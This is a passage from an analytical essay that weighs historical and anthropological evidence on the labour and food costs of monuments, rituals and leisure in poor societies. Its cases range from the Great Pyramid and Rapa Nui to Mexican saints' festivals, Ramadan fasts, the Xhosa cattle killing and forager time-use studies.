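The Great Pyramid at Giza, built for the pharaoh Khufu about 4,600 years ago, has a volume of about 2.6 million cubic metres. In IEEE Spectrum (2020), the energy historian Vaclav Smil estimated its workforce, starting with the energy needed to lift the stone. Raising 6.75 million tonnes by an average of a quarter of the pyramid's height takes about 2.4 trillion joules. He assumed a labourer does 450,000 joules of useful work a day, so the lifting would have taken 5.3 million days of labour, or about 900 men working 300 days a year for 20 years. He added another 900 or so to place and smooth the blocks, and 1,500 to quarry them (his own figures give about 1,730). He then doubled the total to cover overseers, carriers, toolmakers and cooks, which gave about 7,000 workers.

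Smil's lifting figure leaves out friction. *Building the Great Pyramid* (Edwards 2003) starts from an experiment at Karnak in which three men pulled a one-tonne block on a sledge over wet stone. An Egyptian tomb painting shows 172 men dragging a 58-tonne statue, almost exactly the same ratio. On a ramp that rises one metre in ten, overcoming that much friction would take two thirds of the haulers' effort, so Smil's estimate would rise from 900 men to 2,700.

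Edwards estimates that a straight ramp would have needed over three times as much material as the pyramid itself. He doubts that one existed, because nobody has found the rubble. He thinks that teams standing on top of the unfinished pyramid hauled the blocks up its sloping faces.

Smil assumes an implausibly low work output for the labourers. By Edwards's figures, a single trip up a ramp to the top of the half-built pyramid takes each hauler about 500,000 joules, more than Smil allows for a whole day. But Edwards assumes too much work, because a forty-minute round trip would allow fifteen trips in ten hours, which nobody could keep up. The total of 7,000 could therefore be too high or too low.

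Other estimates are larger. *Builders of the Pyramids* (Hawass and Lehner 1997) puts recent estimates closer to 20,000 workers than to the 100,000 that guides reported to the Greek historian Herodotus some two thousand years after the pyramid was built. *Measuring Monumentality and Cooperative Labor Across Human History* (P2P Foundation) quotes 400,000 person-years, which is also 20,000 workers a year if the job took 20 years. It may have taken longer, since papyri from the time show that work continued into at least the 27th year of Khufu's reign (Observatory.wiki, *How Was the Great Pyramid Built So Quickly?*). That would lower every annual figure based on a fixed total by about a quarter.

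To turn these numbers into a share of Egypt's labour, we can assume that half of Smil's estimated population of 1.5 to 1.6 million worked. The cost also depended on the season, because the Nile covered the fields for several months each year. Herodotus heard that the gangs served for three months at a time, and the physicist Kurt Mendelssohn proposed 70,000 seasonal workers and 10,000 permanent masons. The last column of the table assumes that seasonal workers would otherwise have done nothing useful.

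| Workforce | Full-time equivalent | Share of yearly labour | Share if the flood season was idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 all year | 7,000 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 20,000 all year | 20,000 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 for three months | 25,000 | 3.2% | 0% |
| 70,000 for three months, 10,000 all year | 27,500 | 3.5% | 1.3% |

The evidence for seasonal work is thin, and even flood-season labour required extra food. By Smil's figures, hard work raises a man's needs by about 540 calories a day. The extra food for 70,000 men over three months would feed about 4,700 people for a year.

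The builders also ate well. Inside Science reports an estimate that 10,000 workers at Giza ate 105 cattle and 368 sheep or goats every ten days. Rawi Publishing's *Feeding the Forces* estimates that such a supply required grazing on 5 per cent of the Nile Delta and about 3,700 herders, who add about half a percentage point to the shares in the table. The Conversation's *How the ancient Egyptian economy laid the groundwork for building the pyramids* describes the logbook of an official named Merer, whose 40 men shipped stone to Giza. People owed such service to the crown and received food in return, so the builders ate surplus that the ruler had already collected.

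In the models of luxury, a society that permanently moved 2.6 per cent of its labour into building would end up with about 2.6 per cent fewer people, but twenty years is far too short for that to happen. If Egyptian births and deaths responded to income as weakly as Bouscasse and colleagues found for England, the pyramid, the largest stone building of the ancient world, would have left the country with only about 2,000 to 3,500 fewer people, not counting deaths on the site. The pyramid is a serious difficulty for the budget claim, because a country of poor farmers could evidently spare the labour, but it is little evidence of whether such building over many centuries would lead to a people being displaced.

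### Rapa Nui and the story of collapse

Rapa Nui (Easter Island) seems to be a much harsher test. Polynesian settlers reached it between about 1150 and 1280. The island covers 164 square kilometres and has poor soil and little fresh water, yet the settlers' descendants carved hundreds of giant stone statues (moai) and built stone platforms (ahu) to hold them.

In the best-known account of Easter Island, building statues led to the society's collapse. In this story, the population grew to about 15,000, and people cut down the palm forest to support themselves and their building. Famine, war and cannibalism followed, and in the 1600s the population crashed and carving stopped. European visitors in the 1700s found only 1,500 to 3,000 people. If the story were true, the Rapanui would have destroyed their own society by acting on a costly value.

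The story depends on how many people lived on Easter Island before the first Europeans arrived in 1722. Archaeologists estimate the population trend from radiocarbon dates, reasoning that more people leave behind more charcoal and rubbish to date. They add the probability distributions of all the dates into one curve. But converting radiocarbon ages to calendar years distorts the curve, bunching dates together in some centuries and spreading them out in others.

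Lima and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, found population declines between 1430 and 1550 and again between 1640 and 1700, and linked them to drier weather and the loss of palms. DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, argue that the peak before the first decline is probably an artefact. The curve used to convert radiocarbon measurements to calendar dates is steep between about 1375 and 1500, and Lima and colleagues standardised each date in a way that exaggerates spikes in such periods.

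DiNapoli and colleagues used 201 dates from 47 deposits to compare four models of population growth towards a limit. The limit was constant in one model and depended on palm cover, climate or both in the other three. For each model they simulated many population histories, worked out what dates each would have left, and kept the thousand simulations closest to the real record. All four models fitted equally well and showed the population growing steadily until 1722. The estimated effects of climate and palm loss centred on zero.

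This result is weaker than it sounds, because a fall in population could appear in these models only through drought or lost palms, and DiNapoli and colleagues say that their sample may be too small to tell the models apart. The dates can be explained without a collapse, but they don't rule out every kind. DiNapoli and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Mulrooney that tested for a collapse more directly. It simulated the dates that a collapse in about 1680 would have produced, and the dates from real settlements did not match.

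### Genes and gardens

The genetic evidence is stronger. For *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to Paris. These people lived after the supposed collapse but almost certainly before the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raids and then smallpox reduced the population to about 110. A sharp fall in population reduces genetic variety, and the signs remain in the survivors' descendants for many generations.

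The genomes show one population bottleneck, about 800 years before these people were born, when the settlers arrived. After that the population seems to have grown slowly. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues also simulated a crash in the 1600s. Simulations in which only 10 to 50 per cent of the people survived did not fit the genomes, which rules out the popular story of a fall from 15,000 people to 3,000 or fewer. A loss of a fifth or a quarter could have gone undetected.

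A third argument concerns food. The Rapanui grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, where a layer of stones kept the soil moist and added nutrients. For *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (2024), Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues trained a computer model on gardens they had surveyed on foot and applied it to satellite images. They found 0.76 square kilometres of gardens, compared with 4.3 to 21.1 in an earlier survey that had counted roads and lava flows as gardens. They conclude that the gardens could have fed at most about 3,900 people and that the island as a whole supported about 3,000, which matches what the Europeans saw.

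The area and population figures are inconsistent, because 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares but the population estimates use 760. At the same yields, 76 hectares would feed between about 70 and 390 people. Even with half again added for fish and other crops, as Davis and colleagues do, the total would be under 600. If 760 is right, the gardens covered 7.6 square kilometres, well within the earlier range. Some gardens have also disappeared, since the town and modern farms have disturbed about 25 square kilometres. The study is good evidence that the old survey misinterpreted the landscape, but it can't establish how many people the island could feed. The main evidence against a collapse comes from the genomes.

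### What the statues cost

Farming and the rats that came with the settlers can account for the loss of the palms, which the old story blames on moving the statues. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, who worked on both the radiocarbon and the garden studies, argue that islanders walked the statues upright, rocking them from side to side with ropes. In their experiment, 18 people moved a replica of more than four tonnes 100 metres in 40 minutes without any logs. Others think the islanders used sledges, but farming and rats can account for the loss of the palms in that case too.

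The experiment also suggests that moving a statue took little labour. At the same ratio of people to weight, about 50 people could move a 12-tonne statue ten kilometres in about seven days, which is a little over one person-year of work. Carving took longer. Lipo and colleagues mapped the main quarry in three dimensions in 2025 and counted about thirty separate working areas, which suggests that many small groups carved their own statues.

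Nobody has a firm figure for the total labour, but a generous estimate is possible. If the islanders made 1,000 statues over 470 years, and each took 20 person-years including its share of a platform, about 43 people were at work in an average year. That is just under 3 per cent of all labour in a population of 3,000, half of them workers, or about 6 per cent if the average population was half as large. Either share would be a heavy burden compared with the Great Pyramid's, because the work continued for centuries, but neither is obviously ruinous.

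The islanders may have benefited from their monuments. *Rapa Nui monument (ahu) locations explained by freshwater sources*, a study of 93 platforms in the east of the island, compares their positions with those of gardens, fishing grounds and springs, and concludes that fresh water explains where people built. Platforms might have prevented fights by marking who controlled a spring. But people also live near water, so they may simply have built close to home.

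So a poor population kept up a demanding custom for more than four centuries and probably grew throughout, which counts against the budget claim. But the Rapanui, like Edgerton's Tasmanians, can't be used to test the replacement claim, because the nearest inhabited island was at least 1,900 kilometres away. Their genomes contain about 10 per cent Native American ancestry, from contact between about 1250 and 1430, so they were not completely isolated, but there is no sign that anyone tried to take the island before the Europeans came. Communities on the island could have displaced one another, but platforms stand all around the coast, and there seems to have been no rival group without them.

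### Eight centuries of churches

Medieval Europe had rival states and much better records. Prak (2008), in *Megastructures of the Middle Ages*, suggests that building of all kinds made up as much as 5 per cent of the western European economy. Creation of Gothic's *How many built the churches* estimates that about a tenth of the people of the Paris Basin helped build churches in some way at the busiest times. Many of them must have been part-time carters or quarrymen, so church building took a smaller share of total labour.

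Eltjo Buringh, Bruce Campbell, Auke Rijpma and Jan Luiten van Zanden compiled a data series on church building in England, France, Germany, Switzerland, the Low Countries and Italy from 700 to 1500. It records when builders began, enlarged and rebuilt 1,695 churches, and so how much they built per head of population (van Zanden 2020, *Church Building in the Middle Ages*).

Construction increased after 1000, rose sharply in the twelfth century and levelled off by about 1300. It then fell steeply with the famine of the 1310s and the Black Death, and recovered from the early 1400s, mostly in the Low Countries. In Italy, building per head tripled between about 1060 and 1120 and fell to roughly half its 1300 level after the plague. Southern France, by contrast, built more in the fourteenth century, perhaps because the Church was celebrating its suppression of the Cathars, a religious movement.

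The timing of church building fits poorly with Hanson's prediction that people spend more on morals and display in good times. Church building per head fell after the plague, although wages rose. It had boomed while the population was growing and land was becoming scarce. High rents and tithes enriched landlords, bishops and abbeys in those years, so church building seems to have followed the income of the elite rather than the living standards of peasants. Survivors may also have needed fewer new churches because the old ones had spare room.

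*Holy Growth* (Salvo and Weisdorf 2026) offers a partial check from more than 50,000 Italian church buildings. Between 1328 and 1861, a 1 per cent rise in population was associated with about 1.5 per cent more new church area, so new church area per head was higher when the population was larger. A 1 per cent rise in average income was associated with about 1.7 per cent more, but the margin of error is wide, and average income doesn't show which class paid for the churches.

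Van Zanden calls church building probably the best single indicator of economic performance for much of the period. Rijpma, Buringh and colleagues (2017) write in *Church building and the economy during Europe’s ‘Age of the Cathedrals’, 700-1500* that whether it helped or harmed the economy "can be debated". A record of church building that rises and falls with prosperity can't show what the masons would otherwise have done, and it doesn't compare builders with non-builders, since every kingdom in it built churches.

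### Waste as insurance

Some archaeologists think the waste itself could have been useful. In 1989 Robert Dunnell proposed that where harvests vary unpredictably, people who put effort into mounds or rich burials have fewer children and so suffer less in bad years. Madsen, Lipo and Cannon formally modeled this idea in *Reproductive Tradeoffs In Uncertain Environments*.

The model describes bet-hedging, accepting a lower average return in exchange for fewer disasters. Growth compounds across generations, so the right average is the geometric mean (for two generations, the square root of the product of their growth factors). Suppose a family line without monuments multiplies by 1.5 in a good generation and 0.6 in a bad one, while a line that builds monuments multiplies by 1.2 and 0.85. The first has the higher ordinary average, 1.05 against 1.025. But after five good generations and five bad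 ones, 1,000 people in the first line would have about 590 descendants, while the same number in the second would have about 1,100.

Madsen and colleagues also consider a case in which the best number of children is ten in good years, eight in middling years and four in bad ones, and the three kinds of year are equally common. In that case, parents with six children leave the most descendants in the long run. Any custom that uses up time and food and so spaces out births might have the same effect.

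In one simulation, people wandered over a landscape gathering food, had children, and picked up habits from those they met. Some habits used up food, and others set how long to wait between births. Where food grew at a steady rate, people without habits that used up food left more descendants. Where it failed unpredictably, people with those habits did better. Most populations remained a mix of the two types.

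The advantage appears only when harvests vary unpredictably, people find it hard to move away, and each person lives through several shocks, because a single bad decade isn't enough. In the simulations, those who could see and travel further evolved less waste. Stored food and a range of food sources weaken the effect, and dependence on one staple strengthens it.

Dunnell's best evidence comes from eastern North America. Elaborate burials first appeared there along the northern and western edges of the deciduous forest, where nut trees were sparse and yields probably varied most, rather than in the richer woods further south. If people built monuments simply because they had a surplus, the burials should have appeared first in the richer woods. Rapa Nui also seems to fit his argument, because its sweet potatoes depended on rain and its people could not easily leave. Egypt fits badly, because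 the state could store and move grain.

The argument still has to explain why people would build monuments when a rule that delayed marriage would space out births just as well and leave the labour free for growing or storing food. Dunnell's version has an answer, since people can stop building in a bad year and spend the time finding food. But it seems to need selection between groups, because a family that skipped the work and had more children would gain in good years while its neighbours held back. Madsen and colleagues avoid that problem by letting individuals differ in how wasteful they are, though they give up Dunnell's simple picture of a whole population held below its limit.

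They warn that their explanation is sufficient but "not *necessary*" for any particular case. People can cope with uncertain harvests without waste, and waste can spread for other reasons, such as showing strength to rivals. It is also impossible to predict how much a people will build from a climate record alone. They suggest looking at skeletons, which should show longer gaps between births and more people reaching old age where costly customs were common. If the model does apply somewhere, the monuments there were not costly on balance and support Hanson's view that the values of poor people were adaptive.

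### What survives to be counted

Stone and earthworks last far longer than most of what people put their labour into. Moundville's earth mounds and levelled plaza, which took about 19 million basketloads of soil, are still there. Its palisade rotted within decades, and though the townspeople rebuilt it six times, archaeologists know of it only from traces in the ground. A people who put as much labour into timber halls, feasts or dances could look frugal in the archaeological record.

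Salvo and Weisdorf face the same problem with churches, since older ones are less likely to be standing and some regions lost more than others to war and earthquakes. They find similar trends whether or not they include buildings whose dates or sizes they had to estimate. This check deals with gaps in the records of surviving churches, but it can't account for churches that vanished without a record.

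Missing societies matter more to Hanson's argument than missing buildings. Suppose 20 peoples out of 100 built in stone, and archaeologists have found 90 per cent of the builders but only 20 per cent of the non-builders. They would know of 18 builders and 16 non-builders, and would think that more than half of all peoples built monuments. They would also have little idea how often non-builders took land from builders, because the winners might have left only a layer of ash and some plain pots.

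A monument can far outlast the custom that produced it. The three great pyramids at Giza have stood for some 4,500 years, but Khufu, his son Khafre and Menkaure began all three within about a century.

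## Ritual spending: field studies and natural experiments

Feasts leave much less archaeological evidence than pyramids, so the best evidence on the cost of ritual comes from peoples whom anthropologists and economists could visit. Most of them no longer lived in Malthusian societies. But researchers could count their pigs and ask about their budgets, and in two cases the calendar happened to make the same ritual a greater burden for some people than for others.

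### Pigs, gardens and war

Roy Rappaport, an American anthropologist, lived in 1962–63 with the Tsembaga, a group of about 200 gardeners in the highlands of New Guinea. He argued that their seemingly ruinous festival kept their land and their wars under control. *Ritual Regulation of Environmental Relations among a New Guinea People* (Rappaport, 1967) describes a cycle that began at the end of a war, when the men planted a sacred shrub and killed most of their grown pigs for their ancestors and allies. They could not fight again while the shrub stood, and they still owed the ancestors more pigs. The herd grew back over the years until the women who fed it complained and pigs broke into the gardens. The group then uprooted the shrub and held a *kaiko*, a festival lasting about a year, at which they entertained their allies and slaughtered most of the herd. This settled the debt and left them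 free to go to war. The SES Library, a collection of case studies at Arizona State University, gives the length of a cycle as 5 to 25 years.

At its peak, the Tsembaga pig herd numbered about 170 animals and ate more than half of the sweet potatoes the women dug. The Tsembaga cultivated over a third more land before the slaughter than after. Rappaport thought the ritual justified this effort because it stopped the pigs from competing with people for food, let the soil recover, spaced out the wars and provided meat to allies the Tsembaga would need in the next war.

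Later critics doubted that the cycle regulated anything. Rappaport saw only one festival, and Australian officials had already stopped the fighting, so his account of how often wars recurred relied on people's memories. The anthropologist James Peoples objected in 1982 that a benefit to the whole group does not explain why each family would raise pigs for it, and looked for advantages to individuals instead. A simpler objection is that people who wanted to spare their gardens could have kept fewer pigs. Rappaport answered his critics at length in the enlarged edition of *Pigs for the Ancestors* (1984).

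Rappaport's most convincing argument is that the festivals secured allies, because it doesn't depend on the festivals keeping the population in balance with the land. A group of 200 could call on its neighbours in a war only if it had fed them. If that is why the Tsembaga kept so many pigs, the festival was closer to military spending than to a luxury. But nobody has compared the Tsembaga's losses of land and people with those of a similar group that held smaller festivals.

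### Festivals in the budgets of the very poor

Household surveys give a better idea of how much food people forgo for a celebration. *The Economic Lives of the Poor* (2007), by Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, brings together surveys of people living on less than about a dollar a day. These modern households have access to markets and some public services, so they can serve only as a comparison for medieval villagers. In Udaipur, a district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, the median household in this group spent a tenth of its yearly budget on festivals, and only 57 per cent of households said everyone had had enough to eat throughout the year. Banerjee and Duflo calculated that a typical poor household there could have spent up to 30 per cent more on food by giving up festivals, alcohol and tobacco.

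Hungry people evidently do spend money on ritual, which is strong evidence against the budget claim. Poverty also does not determine how much people spend on festivals, since over half of the very poor households in Pakistan and Indonesia spent something on them, but few did in Guatemala or Nicaragua.

The earlier calculation from English records also assumed a share of a tenth of income, which implied a loss of only about 1 or 2 per cent of descendants in each generation. The real loss may be smaller, because families get some of the money back. *Poverty and Public Celebrations in Rural India* (2001) draws on interviews and survey data from South India and argues that celebrations help a family keep up its reputation and the obligations that others owe it, and allow it to compete for status. In related work, the economist Vijayendra Rao found that households which spent more on festivals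 paid lower prices for food and received more invitations to meals.

Obligations are a form of insurance, which a family near subsistence badly needs. But one family can gain status only if another loses it. As with the flowers in Wu's model, a grander wedding may be worthwhile for each family and still leave the village as a whole with less to eat.

### Saints' days at harvest time

Mexican towns provide a rare test of how much a ritual harms a town's economy over centuries. After the conquest, each town acquired a patron saint with a feast day fixed by the Catholic calendar. In some towns the feast fell during maize planting or just after the harvest, and in others it fell in a slack season. Montero and Yang (2022), in *Religious Festivals and Economic Development*, compared the two groups of towns.

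In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, local governments in the Valley of Mexico spent three quarters of their yearly revenue on festivals, and in the 1790s the colonial government imposed limits. Households then took turns as sponsors, and in a typical village 10 to 15 per cent of them served each year. Some sold land to pay for it. In Santiago Yaitepec, in the state of Oaxaca, the food that 28 sponsors provided in 1973 would have fed the whole village for 13.5 days, or nearly 4 per cent of the year. Just over half of their spending went on food and meat, which the guests ate, another fifth on mescal, and only about 5 per cent on fireworks, candles, incense and cigarettes. The custom moved food from richer households to poorer ones. Sponsors won prestige, although neighbours sometimes forced people to serve.

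Towns hardly ever chose their patron saint for the date of the festival. Priests might pick a saint who resembled a local god, or the one on whose day the Spanish had arrived, and some oral histories describe people drawing a name from a bowl. To keep later changes in festival or planting dates from affecting their results, Montero and Yang used the Vatican's dates for saints' days and the best local dates for growing maize, calculated from soil and climate. They counted a festival as badly timed if it fell in the 30 days before planting or the 30 days after harvest. About 12 per cent of municipalities in the old colonial heartland had badly timed festivals, and those municipalities were much like the rest in land, climate and early population.

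| Outcome in towns with a badly timed festival | Difference from other towns |
|---|---|
| Household income, 2010 | about 19% lower (95% range 5–30%) |
| Value of maize per hectare, 2010 | about 7% lower |
| Share of workers in farming, 2010 | 2.8 percentage points higher |
| Gap between better and worse earners, 2010 | about 13% narrower |
| Population density, 1570 and 1650 | no clear difference |
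| Population density, 1900 and 2010 | lower |

The income gap mostly reflects the modern economy, since towns with badly timed festivals were slower to move into services and had less to gain from schooling. The loss of maize is a better guide to the colonial period. If a badly timed festival also reduced a colonial village's harvest by 7 per cent, the village would end up with about 13 per cent fewer people, given the diminishing returns used in the earlier examples.

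The population figures are consistent with this. Epidemics had killed most of the indigenous population by 1650, so land was plentiful and a poor harvest would have done little to limit population. The difference appeared only later, as the population recovered, and the estimates for 1900 are imprecise.

Montero and Yang suggest that nobody noticed the feasts' effect on income. If income in these towns grew by 0.1 per cent a year less than elsewhere, the gap would reach nearly 20 per cent after two centuries. But a feast that takes up the same few days every year lowers output by a constant share, which does not compound. For the gap to widen in this way, the feasts must also have slowed something that grows, such as savings or the move out of farming.

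They also found that people in towns with badly timed festivals were more religious, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and took part in more local groups. Both results come from surveys in 131 municipalities and are of borderline statistical significance. If they are right, the festival strengthened the attachment that kept people from changing its date. 84 per cent of municipalities still celebrate on exactly the official day.

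More than four centuries of competition have therefore not eliminated badly timed festivals, which are about as common as chance would produce. Towns with better-timed festivals grew faster but did not replace their neighbours. This counts against Hanson's claim that neighbours quickly replaced maladapted peasant cultures, though these towns were under a single government, which limited how far one could seize another's land. Because almost every town had a festival, the study can measure only the cost of holding one at the wrong time, not the cost of festivals in general.

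### Longer and shorter fasts

The length of the daily Ramadan fast varies just as arbitrarily, with latitude and season. Muslims take no food or drink between dawn and sunset during Ramadan, which moves through the seasons in a cycle of about 33 years because the Islamic year is 10 or 11 days shorter than the solar one. When Ramadan falls in the northern summer, Turks fast for longer each day than Bangladeshis, who live nearer the equator, and in winter they fast for less time. *Does Religion Affect Economic Growth and Happiness?* (Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott 2015) uses these differences to estimate the effect of a longer fast on 29 countries where at least three quarters of the people were Muslim, from 1950 to 2011. The method controls for lasting differences between countries and for anything that affected all of them in the same year.

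A Ramadan fast that was 10 per cent longer reduced growth in output per worker by about 1.2 percentage points that year. Longer fasts had no effect in countries with few Muslims, which makes a coincidence unlikely. Hunger and tiredness during the month were probably not the only cause. Manufacturing wages rose after longer fasts, which suggests that people chose to work less. Muslims also became less likely to rate work above religion or leisure.

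Longer fasts also made Muslims more satisfied. After a fast 10 per cent longer, they were about 4 or 5 percentage points more likely to call themselves happy and about 12 points more likely to rate their life satisfaction above five out of ten. The second figure is surprisingly large for an extra hour or so of fasting a day, and it relies on surveys conducted in each country only every few years. Hardly any of the interviews took place during Ramadan, so the answers do not just reflect the mood of the holiday.

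Longer fasts affected more and less committed Muslims differently. With a 10 per cent longer fast, the share of Muslims active in a religious organisation fell by about 5 percentage points, while membership of other groups rose by nearly as much. The share attending a mosque at least monthly fell by about 7 points among the third whose age, education and other traits predicted the least commitment, and rose by about 4 points among the most committed third. People also became less likely to agree that most people can be trusted, perhaps because those who left religious organisations joined groups that built less trust.

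Happiness and attendance don't measure how many descendants people leave. The most direct evidence on descendants concerns pregnancy. Almond and Mazumder (2011), cited by Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott, found that fasting in early pregnancy lowers birth weight and leads to long-term disabilities. In a poor village, some of those children would have died. The study of growth can't show the total economic loss from the fast, because it compares longer fasts with shorter ones and never with no fast. Each country also has its share of long and short fasts over the 33 years, so the practice does not push one Muslim country steadily behind another. A rival society without the fast would have had a steady advantage in hours worked, but the size of that advantage is unknown.

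### Whether the cost is the point

In 1992 the economist Laurence Iannaccone predicted this pattern, in which lukewarm members leave and keen ones attend more. A congregation is worth more to each member when the others take part, and demanding rules drive out people who enjoy its help while contributing little. Anthropologists, following William Irons, similarly describe ritual as a hard-to-fake sign of commitment.

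For this to work, a ritual must feel cheaper to loyal members than to others. Let *B* be the value of belonging to the group, *c*ₗ the cost that a loyal member feels, and *c*ₛ the cost that a shirker feels. The ritual keeps out shirkers without losing loyal members only if

*c*ₗ < *B* < *c*ₛ

Suppose belonging to a group is worth 100 days of work a year, in help with the harvest or care in sickness. If the group's prayers and taboos feel like 60 days' work to a believer and 120 to a sceptic, only the believer will join. With easier rules that felt like 30 and 60 days' work, both would join, and the group might then fall apart. The believer's 60 days are a real burden, but he is better off bearing it than living without the group, so a ritual that looks wasteful may still be adaptive.

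Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the idea on 83 communes founded in the United States in the nineteenth century. Communes suit the test because their members shared the work and could easily leave most of it to others. Sosis and Bressler counted the demands each commune made on its members, such as giving up alcohol, tobacco or meat, wearing plain clothes, avoiding outsiders or, in some cases, remaining celibate. Religious communes made more than twice as many demands as secular ones, and the religious communes that made the most demands lasted longest. Among secular communes, the number of demands made no difference to how long they lasted.

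The anthropologist Richard Sosis explained the difference with an idea from Rappaport's later work. A religious rule rests on statements that nobody can disprove, so members do not keep asking whether it is worthwhile. A secular commune has to justify its ban on coffee by results, and members drop it when the results disappoint. The inequality also suggests that a ban with no sacred meaning can't separate loyal members from shirkers, because it annoys both about equally.

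The commune data have some weaknesses. Communes that lasted had more time to add rules and left more records of them for historians to find. The founders' devotion may also explain both the strict rules and the communes' survival. And members of a failed commune usually went home rather than starving, so a commune's survival is a poor measure of how many descendants its members left. The Hutterites did combine strict rules with very large families, which raises the question in the title of another paper by Sosis, *Why aren't we all Hutterites?* Part of his answer is that performing rituals changes what people feel. Nonbelievers see only the burden of the rituals, so they don't join.

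Henrich's explanation for celibate priests, that sacrifice makes a belief convincing to others, could also apply here. Strict communes could have lasted because they kept out shirkers or because they convinced their own children to stay, and the commune data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Pressure from rivals could make rituals costlier. Sosis, Howard Kress and James Boster reported in 2007 that, across 60 societies, those that fought more often had costlier initiation rites for men. If such rites were pure waste, the replacement claim would predict the opposite. The finding fits the idea that the rites help men trust each other in battle, but it doesn't prove it, since frequent war could also make people value toughness for its own sake.

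### The Xhosa cattle killing

Obeying a demand for sacrifice can also destroy a people. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a teenage girl among the Xhosa of what is now South Africa, said the ancestors had told her that the people must kill their cattle, destroy their grain and stop planting. The dead would then rise, new cattle would appear, and the colonists would be gone. Her uncle Mhlakaza and the paramount chief, Sarhili, supported the prophecy. According to the Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026), the Xhosa killed between 300,000 and 400,000 cattle in 1856 and 1857, and about 40,000 people died in the famine that followed.

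By the time of the prophecy, the Xhosa had lost wars against the Cape Colony in 1846–47 and 1850–53, and with them much of their land. Lungsickness, a cattle disease that arrived from Europe in 1853, was killing their herds. The historian Jeff Peires has argued that the disease made the prophecy believable. A man who expected to lose most of his cattle to lungsickness also gave up less by obeying the prophecy and killing them.

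The demand was hard to resist because the dead would rise only if everyone complied, so each failure of the prophecy could be blamed on those who had kept their animals. South African History Online's *Cattle Killing Movement* describes how the movement divided the Xhosa. One chief, Maqoma, urged another, Sandile, to execute men who went on cultivating. Believers needed the sceptics to sacrifice their cattle too, whereas a religious commune could carry on after a sceptic left. The sacrifice also consumed the herds and grain that people would have needed to help each other.

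The colonial governor, Sir George Grey, used the famine to conquer the Xhosa. He obstructed private relief, moved starving people into labour for colonists and gave much of the emptied land to white settlers. He blamed the disaster on a plot by the chiefs to start a war, but historians have found no good evidence of one. Peires notes that 29,142 Xhosa had registered for work in the Cape Colony by the end of 1857, not counting those who entered illegally or found refuge with neighbouring peoples.

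Hanson could fairly cite the Xhosa cattle-killing, because people who held a ruinous belief lost their land within two years to rivals who did not share it. But the Xhosa had been losing land to the same rivals for decades before anyone killed cattle on Nongqawuse's orders, so the belief cannot have been the main reason for their losses. The belief was also a new response to defeat and disease, not an inherited custom that selection had failed to remove, and it collapsed as soon as the dead failed to rise.

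## Leisure: time-use studies and the length of the working year

If Wu is right about migration, leisure should be scarce wherever people can move. It is also the hardest luxury to measure, because people don't write down when they rest, whereas a sacrificed ox may appear in a village's accounts or rubbish heap. The evidence comes from anthropologists who recorded what people were doing at different times of day, and from historians who infer the length of the working year from wages.

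### How many hours foragers work

Until the 1960s most anthropologists believed that hunter-gatherers had to look for food all day just to stay alive. Marshall Sahlins's 1972 chapter *The Original Affluent Society* argued that hunter-gatherers were affluent because they wanted little and could get it easily.

Sahlins relied mainly on two studies. In July 1964 Richard Lee spent four weeks at a camp of !Kung foragers at Dobe, in the Kalahari Desert, noting when each adult left to look for food and when they came back. They went out on about two and a half days a week, for about six hours each time. This brought in 2,140 calories per person per day, compared with the 1,975 Lee estimated they needed. The other study, from Arnhem Land in northern Australia in 1948, followed two small camps for up to two weeks. Adults there spent about four or five hours a day getting food, preparing it and repairing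 weapons.

David Kaplan, in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000), collected the objections to both. The Fish Creek camp in Arnhem Land consisted of nine adults whom the researchers had picked up at a mission station and persuaded to live on wild food. By the fifth day, several of the men were threatening to leave and buy flour and rice. The camp also had no children. At Hemple Bay, which had five, adults worked over an hour a day longer, and Sahlins himself suggested that the children were the reason. A camp without children is therefore a poor guide to leisure in a population that was replacing itself.

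Lee did not at first count work done in camp, such as cracking nuts, butchering game, fetching water and making tools. When he added these tasks in 1984, his estimate of the working week rose from 15–20 hours to more than 40. Hawkes and O'Connell (1981), in *Affluent hunters?*, estimated that women among the Alyawara of central Australia may once have needed up to 70 hours a week to collect and process enough food for themselves alone. They inferred this figure for traditional conditions rather than observing it, but they attributed the gap between their results and Lee's to the method of counting.

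| People | Work counted | Men, hours a week | Women, hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| !Kung, Lee's first count | getting food outside camp | 15–20 (both sexes) | 15–20 (both sexes) |
| !Kung, Lee's later count | the same, plus tools and housework | 44.5 | 40.1 |
| Fish Creek | getting and preparing food, repairing weapons | 26 | 27 |
| Hemple Bay | the same | 36 | 36 |
| Eight small-scale societies, people who did no commercial work | all work, including childcare | 45–47 | 53 |

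The last row comes from *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich 2019), which has the best data. Anthropologists visited randomly chosen people at random times of day over a year or two and recorded what each was doing. If they found a woman working on half of their visits over a 14-hour day, she worked about 49 hours a week. The data cover 863 adults in eight societies of foragers, gardeners, herders and farmers between 1972 and 1987. Men whose work was entirely commercial worked 10 to 15 more hours a week than men who did no commercial work, while women worked about 53 hours a week regardless of how much of their work was commercial.

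The observers did not record activity at night, and night work could add as much as four hours a week. All eight societies already had some trade, and they varied a great deal. The Efe of central Africa, the closest to full-time foragers, worked less than six of the other seven. Still, a person who sleeps eight hours a night has 112 waking hours a week, so even 53 hours of work leaves more than half of them for eating, resting, talking and ritual. That is hard to reconcile with a strict form of the budget claim.

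Some of this free time may have been work. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner, whom Kaplan quotes, estimated that a 14-hour !Kung work week could become a 40-hour one if it included the time spent maintaining social ties, which they would need when food ran out. Work can be hard to distinguish from leisure in rich countries too. In *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, Holden Karnofsky remarks that an anthropologist from another planet might mistake many hours in an office for pleasant socialising.

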